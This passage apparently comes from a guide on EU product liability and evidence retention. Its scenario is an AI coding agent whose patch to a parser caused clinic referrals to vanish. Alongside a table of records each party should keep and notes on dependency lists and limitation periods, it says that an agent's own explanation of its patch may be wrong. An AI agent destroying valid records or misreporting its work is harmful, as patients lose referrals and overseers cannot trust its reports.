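| Model version, instructions and log of the agent's actions | Security firm | Whether anyone told the agent to preserve valid records |
| Results of every check, including failures | Security firm and foundation | That nobody compared output on real referrals |
| Reviewer's name, time spent and what they checked | Security firm and foundation | What the engineer's signature meant |
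| Release approvals and dates | Foundation | Who could have stopped the patch |
| Exact version of every component in each installation | Scheduling company | Which clinics received it |
| Update history, and counts of records received and stored | Clinic | When referrals began to disappear |

The agent's log should include the files it opened, the commands it ran and the results it saw. The agent's own explanation of the patch isn't enough, because it may be wrong. Rerunning the agent may not help either, since it can produce a different patch, and the model's developer may have withdrawn the model.

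The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to list their components, but the list only has to include top-level dependencies. If the parser is a dependency of another package, it could be missing from the list. Makers should list indirect dependencies too, including vendored copies.

Injured people normally have three years to sue after learning about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Claims under the directive usually expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company that deletes the agent's log after 90 days to save storage could therefore destroy the best evidence long before anyone knows it is needed.

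Companies that keep few records, so that there is less to use against them, take a risk in the EU. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from its data. Good records can protect a company too. The scheduling company has a much better defence if it can show from its records that it never authorised the new parser and that the clinic installed it by hand.
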